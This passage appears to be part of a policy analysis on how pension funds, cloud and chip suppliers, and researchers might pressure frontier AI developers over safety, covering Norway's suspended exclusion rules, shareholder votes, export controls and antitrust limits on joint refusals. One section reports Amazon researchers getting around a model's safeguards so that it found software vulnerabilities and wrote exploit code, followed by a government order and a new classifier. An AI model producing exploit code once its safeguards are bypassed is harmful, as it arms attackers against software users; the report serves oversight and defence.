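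The exclusion therefore gives xAI no reason to test its models more carefully, because better testing would not answer any of the fund's objections. AkademikerPension never approached SpaceX, because it judged that Musk's control made the company immune to shareholder pressure. It based this partly on its experience with Tesla, which Musk also runs. The fund had excluded Tesla in 2025 over the carmaker's clashes with European labor unions, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX*.

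The amount of money was also small. If AkademikerPension would otherwise have put 1 percent of its assets into the share sale, it withheld $250 million, or about 0.3 percent of the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised.

### A Canadian fund that kept its investment

The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board (CPPIB) had put about $416 million into xAI's data-center expansion in Memphis. In late December 2025, reports emerged that people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of women and children without consent. Critics asked what standards CPPIB applied to its investments. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Canada's largest pension fund faces scrutiny* reported that CPPIB condemned the misuse but kept the investment, and said it would push xAI to adopt safeguards. CPPIB wanted Grok to block such images before generating them, and also sought an independent safety assessment, transparency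 reports and board oversight.

xAI did restrict Grok's image features, but pressure from governments is a more likely cause than pressure from CPPIB. xAI announced the restrictions in the same week that Indonesia and Malaysia banned the platform, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. CPPIB was still describing its demands as something it would push for after xAI had made the announcement. xAI also said it would restrict the features in places where such images are illegal, as one would expect from a company responding to the law.

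CPPIB may have pressed xAI privately before that. An independent safety assessment of Grok would be better evidence of CPPIB's influence, because it would go beyond stopping the images that got xAI into trouble.

### Pension money in private AI companies

Many pension funds own a small part of an AI developer without having chosen to. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, have invested in 32 companies whose generative AI has current or possible military uses. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The number of funds does not measure how much the developers depend on pension money.

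This analysis focuses on war and human rights, and acting on it could work against a safety threshold. A fund that excluded all 32 companies would drop Anthropic, which has the best grade in the *AI Safety Index*.

Pension funds usually invest in private companies through venture capital firms. The firm picks the companies but typically supplies less than 5 percent of the money. Pension funds and other large investors supply most of the rest. A pension fund that invests this way generally can't sell its stake in one developer or put a proposal to that developer's shareholders. It has the most influence before it commits money to the firm's next fund, when it can still negotiate the terms.

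The Business and Human Rights Centre recommends using that moment to demand disclosure of military uses and to rule out some investments. It notes that pension funds already negotiate fees and exclusion lists. A fund that asks for too much may lose its place to one that asks for nothing, so the strategy works better if several large funds make the same demand.

### How Norway suspended its exclusions

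In August 2025 Norway's oil fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American construction machinery maker, over the use of the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The fund's ethics advisers had pushed for the sale, and the US government publicly expressed concern about it. The fund had also sold half of its Israeli holdings under political pressure over the war in Gaza.

The Council on Ethics planned to look at technology companies next. A United Nations report that July had said Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet gave almost the entire Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technology. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the Caterpillar sale would become a "template", according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). The fund might then have had to sell technology shares worth as much as $230 billion,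 about 11 percent of its value.

On November 4, 2025, Norway's parliament passed an urgent government proposal to pause the rules, with votes from the two largest center-right opposition groups. Three days later the government appointed a committee to review them (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, 2025). In the meantime, the council could tell Norges Bank about companies that might be breaking the guidelines but could not recommend excluding them. The bank could talk to companies, vote its shares, and sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate, but could not exclude companies on ethical grounds.

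Stoltenberg mainly argued that the fund is meant to own shares in a broad range of the world's companies. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 percent of its shareholdings, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget. Stoltenberg said selling even one of them could harm the fund's status as an index fund and threaten the welfare state, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules*. The government also argued that civilian and military technology had become less distinct, which made it harder to tell when a company was contributing to abuses.

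Critics thought the government was exempting companies because they were powerful. Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, said, "If you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want." Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left party, accused the government of accommodating President Trump and "tech oligarchs" at the expense of its people's moral convictions.

The financial argument is weaker than the $230 billion figure makes it seem, because the fund would have used the proceeds to buy other shares. The cost would have depended on how the two sets of shares performed afterwards. If the technology shares had earned 5 percentage points a year more than their replacements, Norway would have missed out on $11.5 billion a year, or about 0.5 percent of the fund. If they had earned less, Norway would have gained. But a government that relies on the fund for a quarter of its budget has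 some reason to avoid a risk that large, and the sale might also have provoked the United States.

### What the review committee proposed

The committee reported in October 2026. It recommended engagement before exclusion and proposed that the Council on Ethics assess how serious a company's violations are but no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose between engagement and exclusion, and would continue to publish the names of excluded companies and the reasons, as NHH reported.

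The bank already had the final say, but under the old system it could keep a company the council wanted to exclude only by rejecting a public recommendation. The new system would let it keep Microsoft and talk to the company instead, without anyone having to suspend a rule. That would make another crisis less likely, but it would also make the threat of exclusion less credible to companies.

Most of the public argument about the report concerned a different proposal, which would let the fund own some makers of nuclear weapons. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the government planned to hold a hearing before making its own proposal.

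### Thresholds and the largest companies

Norway excluded 189 companies between 2005 and 2021 without suspending its rules, but suspended them when they might have required it to exclude several of the largest companies in its portfolio. Excluding companies that make up a large part of the market raises their cost of capital more, as the formula implies, but it also makes the fund's holdings differ more from the index. A threshold is therefore hardest to enforce where it would put the most pressure on companies.

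After November 2025, the managers of a very large technology company would have good reason to doubt that Norway would ever exclude it, and so less reason to reform.

A safety threshold would run into the same problem. If Norway's fund required a C in the *AI Safety Index*, it would have to sell its shares in Meta, one of the seven large technology companies. It would also have to sell Alphabet if Google DeepMind's score fell by just 0.02 points. Trustees who adopted such a rule without planning for these sales might suspend it too.

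Funds could make the rule more durable by deciding in advance how far they are willing to depart from the index. For example, a fund could promise to hold half the normal amount of any developer below the threshold. This is a smaller penalty than exclusion, but a company might find it more believable. A fund can also exclude a company before it joins the index. AkademikerPension excluded SpaceX before its shares were listed, so it didn't have to sell a huge amount of listed stock.

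### What investors ask of AI companies

Most large investors who try to influence AI companies do so as owners, and their demands are often vague or unrelated to the safety of frontier models. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews, across 12 countries. The roundtables covered what investors could aim for and what help they would need. The initiative found that people who work on AI governance currently give investors little attention. The participants came mainly from teams that engage with listed companies, so they are probably more interested in the subject than investors in general.

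Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their published policies on how they vote their shares. Yet in a survey the report cites, 96 percent of 800 institutional investors said they were actively investing in AI-related opportunities.

Two smaller funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, were the first US public pension funds to put AI oversight into their voting policies. San Francisco's fund may vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. Without such an incident, it generally won't base its vote on AI. This policy could punish a company for an expensive product failure, but the vote would come too late to prevent a disaster, and the policy ignores harm that falls only on people who aren't shareholders.

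Some European investors go further. The British pension fund Railpen will consider voting against a director if a company's AI causes severe harm to society and its governance is inadequate. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, expects companies to put extra controls on AI systems that pose severe risks, and to have their systems independently verified and regularly audited. These checks are close to the outside testing that a safety threshold might require. The fund could therefore press Alphabet or Meta on safety under its existing policy, even while it cannot exclude them.

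Some investor engagement on AI puts little pressure on frontier developers to test their models. In 2025, the California teachers' pension fund asked 18 companies about AI's effects on their workers. The asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on companies that build AI into business software, partly because smaller companies give it better access to their managers.

Fear of legal liability could make trustees more demanding. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that once someone has publicly named a risk, a trustee who ignored it cannot later claim that nobody knew. The letter about xAI's "unpriced risks" is an attempt to put SpaceX's investors in that position. But the argument is weak if a developer's safety has little effect on its investors' returns. Majority Action also reports that interpretations of trustees' duties in the United States have narrowed.

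### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders can also vote on proposals about AI, but these have received little support. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4 percent of the vote in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The best result in 2026 was 18.4 percent, for a request that Amazon report on how AI and data centers affect its climate targets. One AI proposal at IBM got 2.4 percent, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

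Newer, less popular proposals probably account for much of the drop in average support between 2025 and 2026. Proposals that came up in both years got similar support each time. Support for a report on the use of data in AI went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta, while support for the Amazon climate proposal fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that investors became less concerned.

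Founders' votes make support among other shareholders look weaker than it is. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7 percent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every ten-vote share was voted as the board recommended and subtracting those votes.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without ten-vote shares |
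|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Give the board's audit committee formal responsibility for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |

For example, the proposal on training data got about 1.5 billion of 12.4 billion votes. Without the 8.4 billion votes attached to the ten-vote shares, it got 1.5 billion of 4 billion.

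Every AI proposal would have failed even without those shares. Founder control decided the vote on equal voting rights, but on AI, most other shareholders also sided with the board. In the model by Broccardo and colleagues, voting works if most shareholders care at least a little about the harm and the vote is binding. On this evidence, the first condition does not hold at Alphabet for the AI proposals shareholders have seen. Shareholders might respond differently to a request for outside testing before release, which was not on the ballot.

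Passing one of these proposals would have changed little by itself, since most asked only for a report. The closest Alphabet came to a concession was creating a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board, which it cited when it opposed the audit committee proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal changed what the company did. But Alphabet set up the committee in October 2025, about eight months before the vote, and may have had other reasons for doing so. The committee met once that year. This change in governance could lead to safer conduct, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

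Getting a proposal to a vote is also becoming harder. In 2026, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. None of the seven proposals Amazon tried to exclude that year reached a vote, compared with four of 12 in 2025. Across the market, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

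Investors can't rely on these votes at every developer either. OpenAI is still private, and Musk can outvote everyone else at SpaceX. If investors follow Norway's committee and try engagement first, the developers they most want to influence may be the ones most able to ignore them.

### The comparison with fossil fuels

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to own AI shares. A commenter on a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post by the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI safety donors who invest in AI companies to climate donors who invest in oil. Others think the comparison fails. They argue that investors could give up fossil fuels only because solar panels and batteries had become cheap, and that investors committed to doing so once it no longer cost them much. They see no such substitute for AI, so they expect other investors to keep funding it unless governments intervene.

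Supporters of divestment reply that AI has substitutes, including ordinary software and the people whose work it replaces. They also describe a feedback loop in which less investment makes an industry less profitable and less popular, and therefore easier to regulate, which puts off more investors. On this view, well-known critics of AI weaken the effect when they buy AI shares or promote AI products. Skeptics accept that a less profitable industry would be easier to regulate, but think refusing to invest has a negligible effect on profits.

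Green and Vallee found that coal companies with stricter banks borrowed less than other coal companies in the same country. Cheap solar power was equally available to all of them, so cheap alternatives cannot explain the whole effect. But they probably made it easier for owners to close coal plants, and no similar technology is ready to replace frontier AI.

The lack of a substitute for frontier AI is a better objection to refusing to deal with the whole industry than to setting a safety threshold. A customer may have no good alternative to frontier AI but can switch developers, and an investor can sell shares in xAI's parent company and buy shares in Anthropic. A threshold needs only some developers that pass it and some that fail but could improve.

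Both sides also have to consider whether developers need the money. In *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a 2023 discussion on the same forum, a commenter suggested comparing how short of money AI safety groups and technology companies are. If the safety groups are shorter of money, donors might do more good by owning technology shares and giving away the gains. If the companies are, selling may be better, even at a loss.

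By that test, a refusal would have put little pressure on most large developers in 2026. Anthropic had plenty of cash even before its share sale. Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, while its capital spending was $91.4 billion, up 74 percent from the year before. The pressure could increase if that spending keeps growing. Another 74 percent rise would take it to about $159 billion, nearly all the cash that Alphabet's operations generated in 2025.

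xAI did need money, for chips, electricity and data centers. Skeptics of its merger with SpaceX pointed out that the deal solved this problem, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The merger also made xAI harder to refuse, since investors who want SpaceX's rockets and satellites now have to own xAI too. A developer with a poor safety grade found a richer owner, and its grade went from D to F in the next edition of the index.

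The weaker-than-expected interest in OpenAI's funding round is the best recent evidence that investor sentiment matters. A large investor in that round might have been able to ask for a safety commitment in return. But a company cannot tell from weak demand alone that it should become safer.

The political part of the feedback loop is harder to test. Norway's experience supports the idea that successful companies are harder to restrain, since its government suspended its own rules partly because the companies had become so valuable to the fund. It also suggests that owning AI shares can affect a government's judgment. A country that pays for a quarter of its budget from a fund heavily invested in technology shares has a financial reason to oppose laws that would reduce those companies' profits. Selling the shares would remove that reason, even if the sale had no effect on the companies.

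But investors who want regulation can ask governments for it directly instead of waiting for divestment to bring it about. So far they seem to be doing little of this. The investor network PRI reported that investors were largely absent from the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

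## Cases: suppliers of computing power

A developer can replace an investor much more easily than it can replace a supplier of chips or data centers, so a supplier's refusal should be harder to ignore. Yet no large supplier appears to have cut off a frontier developer over safety. The closest case came in June 2026, when Amazon told the US government about a weakness in a new Anthropic model, and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models until July 1.

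### Where one refusal would hurt

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips designed by other companies, above all Nvidia. Cloud companies put the chips in data centers and rent them to developers. The table gives approximate market shares for 2025, based on estimates by the research firms TrendForce (manufacturing) and Synergy Research Group (cloud services). The shares cover all customers, not just AI developers.

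| Stage | Main suppliers | What a refused customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for advanced chips | ASML, 100% | Nothing for many years |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC, about 70%, and more for advanced AI chips | Redesign the chip for Samsung or Intel |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, probably over 80% | Adapt its software to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD |
| Cloud services | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Move to a rival or a smaller provider, or build |

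ASML and TSMC have the least competition, but they would struggle to single out one developer. ASML sells to a handful of chipmakers and does not control who rents the finished chips. TSMC could refuse to make a chip that a developer designed for its own use, but it cannot tell which of Nvidia's chips will end up with xAI. Cloud companies have more competitors, but they know which developers they supply and can cut them off.

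A supplier's stage in the supply chain also affects how quickly its refusal harms a developer. If Nvidia stops selling to a developer that owns its data centers, the developer can keep using the chips it has, so the refusal affects its next model before its current products. If a developer rents its chips from a cloud company, that company can cut off access to the chips its current products run on.

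Google designs its own chips and owns its data centers, so no cloud company could cut off Google DeepMind, although TSMC could stop making the chips. xAI's parent, SpaceX, owns data centers but fills them with Nvidia chips. By Forlini's figures, Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for the data centers it is leasing for itself. It will still depend on other companies to find the sites and power and to manage the buildings.

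SpaceX is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power and one of the easiest to lose, because its agreements have a 90-day notice period. The agreements come to about $37 billion a year at full delivery. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which average about $34 billion a year in total.

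Anthropic may already depend heavily on SpaceX. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided about $5 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That would be about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic reported in compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter.

A developer refused by a supplier would have more alternatives if it could train a model across many small sites instead of one large one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that new training methods could allow this and let developers avoid rules written for large clusters. A refused developer could use the same methods to replace one big cloud company with ten small ones, if the small ones had spare chips.

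### What a supplier could require

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes how cloud companies could help governments regulate frontier AI. These companies could protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by restricting access. An earlier proposal by Egan and Heim (summarized in *Beyond Training*, 2026) would require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering.

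These are proposals for regulation, but a supplier could write similar terms into its own contracts. Suppose a developer wants to rent 100,000 chips. The supplier could provide 40,000 immediately and the rest after outside testers confirm that they had 30 days to test the developer's latest model. Few suppliers would shut down a customer's whole business over one missed test, so if the developer then released a model without such testing, the supplier could hold back the next batch of chips and end the contract only after a second breach.

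Suppliers already attach staged commercial conditions to their funding. Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). An Amazon credit facility for Anthropic becomes available in steps as Amazon delivers compute (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Google could presumably have asked for a safety target as well. A revenue target may work against safety, because it penalizes delays for testing.

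Elon Musk came closest to setting a safety condition. When SpaceX began renting compute to Anthropic in May 2026, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The developer Simon Willison, on his weblog, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was not in the formal press release.

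A condition this vague gives Anthropic little guidance on what to change. SpaceX may not need it to end the agreements, because the 90-day clause lets either side leave without giving a reason. Musk also said that SpaceX might want the capacity back if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX ended the agreements, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so for safety or business reasons.

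Someone still has to check whether a developer meets a more precise condition. A cloud company can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but that does not show whether the customer's safety tests were any good. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring customers' activity on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with methods that protect privacy. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. An independent tester could avoid this problem by telling the supplier only whether the developer passed.

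Suppliers also lose this influence once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with enough hardware can then run it. *Beyond Training* cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete. A supplier could still refuse to help train the developer's next model.

### What a supplier would lose by refusing

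Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also own much of the company. After Anthropic's November share sale, Amazon held 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued the two stakes at over $300 billion. If refusing to supply Anthropic cut its value by a tenth, Amazon and Google would together lose more than $30 billion on their shares.

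The ties extend further up the supply chain. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock in the same sale, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, and OpenAI agreed at the time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

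A supplier that refused would also give up orders. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can cancel if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. If Amazon withheld compute over safety and no clause allowed it to, Amazon would risk losing whatever Anthropic had not yet paid.

How much this matters depends on how easily the supplier can find another customer. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity because compute was scarce. After reports in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026).

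A supplier's refusal to serve a developer is more powerful during a chip shortage, because the supplier can rent the same chips to someone else while the developer has trouble replacing them. When chips are plentiful, the supplier loses a customer and the developer finds another supplier within weeks.

Suppliers that compete with their customers have a different reason to refuse them, which does not promote safety. SpaceX develops Grok and could train it on the computing capacity it supplies to Anthropic. If SpaceX did so for competitive reasons, a developer with a failing grade in the *AI Safety Index* would gain at the expense of the developer with the highest grade.

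### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a review. The reviewers did not read the unit's files, but they found support for parts of the reporting in Microsoft's business records. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

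The unit seems to have lost very little. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the first article. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. There is no good evidence that the surveillance stopped.

Microsoft did end its own part in the storage, which is enough if the aim of refusing is to avoid complicity. The case also shows that a large cloud company will sometimes enforce its terms against an important customer, at least after damaging press coverage. But Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli military, so it gave up only part of the business.

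An AI developer would probably find it harder to switch suppliers than Unit 8200 did. Any large cloud company can store 8,000 terabytes of recordings, but few could find several hundred thousand advanced chips for a new customer. The developer would probably also have less warning. Unit 8200 apparently had weeks between the first article and the cutoff, which was enough time to move its data.

### Chip export controls on China

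Export controls are the largest refusal of compute so far, though the decision was the US government's, not the suppliers'. Since October 2022 the government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the limits several times. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the first rules so that it could keep its Chinese customers. A year later the government restricted those chips too.

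The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already obtained some of the slower chips and used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. To make up for the chips' slower connections, DeepSeek rewrote the software that moves data between them. It also did much of the arithmetic at lower precision and designed the model so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters were active at a time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was chip restrictions, not money. The controls evidently made compute scarcer, and DeepSeek responded by using less of it.

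The United States went further with Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and in January 2025 added it to a list of companies subject to American export restrictions. A year later Z.ai announced an image model that it had trained entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

None of this gave the developers a reason to become safer. The US government's stated aim was to limit China's military and technological capabilities, and it did not offer to sell chips to a company that tested its models better. The increase in the chance of readmission, in the inequality from the theory of thresholds, was therefore zero.

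The *AI Safety Index* shows no improvement either. Z.ai and DeepSeek got lower grades in July 2026 than in the previous edition, and Alibaba Cloud's grade did not change. The controls probably did not cause those declines, because xAI's grade also fell even though it could buy all the Nvidia chips it could afford. Chinese developers run some safety checks, but a simpler explanation for those is Chinese law, which since August 2023 has required companies to assess the security of many public chatbots before release.

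### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

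According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its findings to administration officials on the evening of June 11 despite its large stake in Anthropic, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on June 12 trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it and provided no details of the threat.

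At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an order under export control law, which also restricts chip sales to China. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic changed its safeguards to get the order lifted. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company describes training an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging such weaknesses. The government lifted the controls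 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. ABC News reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) that Mythos remained limited to US organizations the government had approved.

This is stronger evidence that safety conduct changed than the other cases involving AI developers. The new classifier targets the exact technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic built it while it could not sell the models. Anthropic might have fixed the weakness anyway after hearing about it, but probably less urgently. The order had less to do with the promise of early access, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years.

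It is less clear how much the change improved safety. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. If so, the classifier makes Fable less useful to defenders without denying attackers much.

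Amazon could have acted alone by removing Fable from its cloud, but customers could still have used the model through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself, so the fraction replaced would have been high. The order closed all these routes at once. It also seems to have achieved within hours what the administration's earlier request had not.

The order may also have influenced other developers by showing what could happen to a company that declined a request from the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

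State compulsion also has drawbacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent and fair legal process. The government's letter did not explain the specific concern, so Anthropic could not tell from it what to fix. The same administration had punished Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute for keeping two of its limits, so developers cannot assume that government pressure will favor more safeguards.

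### When suppliers refuse together

A developer refused by one cloud company may go to a rival. The rivals could refuse too, but competition law makes this risky.

In the United States, a company can generally choose its customers, with some exceptions for monopolists. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements not to supply someone. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small appliance store accused a larger rival of getting manufacturers to stop supplying it. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott would be illegal even if the victim was a single small shop.

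Courts now examine the effects of many joint refusals before ruling them illegal. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that a joint refusal is more likely to be automatically illegal if the companies have market power or control something their target needs to compete. An agreement between Amazon, Microsoft and Google to deny computing power to a rival developer might well meet both conditions.

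Safety is a weak defense in American antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Companies have more freedom to develop safety standards together if the process is objective and competitors cannot use it to exclude one another. They could probably fund an independent body to define a good safety test, but promising to cut off every developer that failed it would be much riskier legally.

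Suppliers can make the same decision separately. Suppose Amazon announces in January that it will not supply developers graded below C, and Microsoft reads the announcement and adopts the same rule in March. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone is not enough to show an illegal agreement. But if Amazon had emailed Microsoft in February to ask whether it would follow, that email could be evidence of one.

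The substitution problem also makes parallel refusals look suspicious. Turning away a customer worth $10 billion a year is usually bad business if a rival will serve it, so a court may suspect that each supplier expected its rivals to refuse too. Each supplier would be safer with a written record of its own reasons for refusing, such as fear of liability or of damage to its reputation.

European Union law makes a similar distinction, but treats contact between competitors strictly. The EU's top court held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel behavior proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for illegal coordination.

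Safety is more likely to be accepted as a justification under EU law. The EU's treaty allows a restrictive agreement if the agreement brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. That agreement was effectively an industry-wide threshold. But it removed products from sale without cutting off any company, and the savings on electricity bills were easy to calculate. Cloud companies would find it much harder to estimate the benefit of avoiding a rare AI disaster.

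In Europe a dominant supplier can also break competition law by acting alone. The toolmaker Hilti argued that it had restricted sales to protect customers from other companies' unsafe nails. In 1991 an EU court ruled that public authorities, not a dominant company, should deal with dangerous products. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to a developer it considered reckless, a court could reject its safety argument for the same reason, particularly if the developer had no realistic alternative.

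A government can remove much of this legal risk. The US Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. Cloud companies could therefore ask the government to approve a joint safety threshold, but the government would then have a say in what the threshold required.

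## Cases: researchers and staff

Any researcher can turn down a job alone without giving a reason, whereas cloud companies that agree to refuse a developer together may break competition law. When one researcher refuses, though, the developer can easily hire another. Researchers and staff have won concessions by acting together, but most were small, and the best known lasted less than seven years.

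### What a developer loses when someone declines a job

According to the replaceability argument, declining a job changes little because somebody else will take it. The developer loses only the difference between the person who declined and the next candidate, though it may also have to wait longer or pay a higher wage.

Suppose a researcher would do 100 units of work a month for two years, or 2,400 units in total. The researcher declines the job, and the next candidate starts a month later and does 95 units a month. The developer gets 2,185 units, about 9 percent less. If the developer also has to raise a $1 million annual salary by 5 percent to fill the job, it pays roughly another $100,000 over the two years. If the researcher who declined goes to a rival developer, the industry as a whole may lose nothing.

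The argument is much weaker for people with rare skills. If the next candidate does only 60 units a month and takes six months to find, the developer loses 55 percent of the work. Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each in 2025, which suggests that developers think some researchers are this hard to replace.

The argument that anyone who refuses will be replaced is also weak when many people refuse together. If 100 qualified people want 50 jobs, one refusal brings in the 51st candidate, but 60 refusals leave ten jobs empty. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board could not have replaced nine tenths of the company, and Altman was back within five days. But staff power does not always favor caution, since these employees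 were overruling the board, which was meant to keep OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for safety jobs. If a careful tester who would find 20 serious flaws a year declines the job, and the next candidate finds 15, the developer saves no money and its users are exposed to five more flaws.

### The boycott of KAIST

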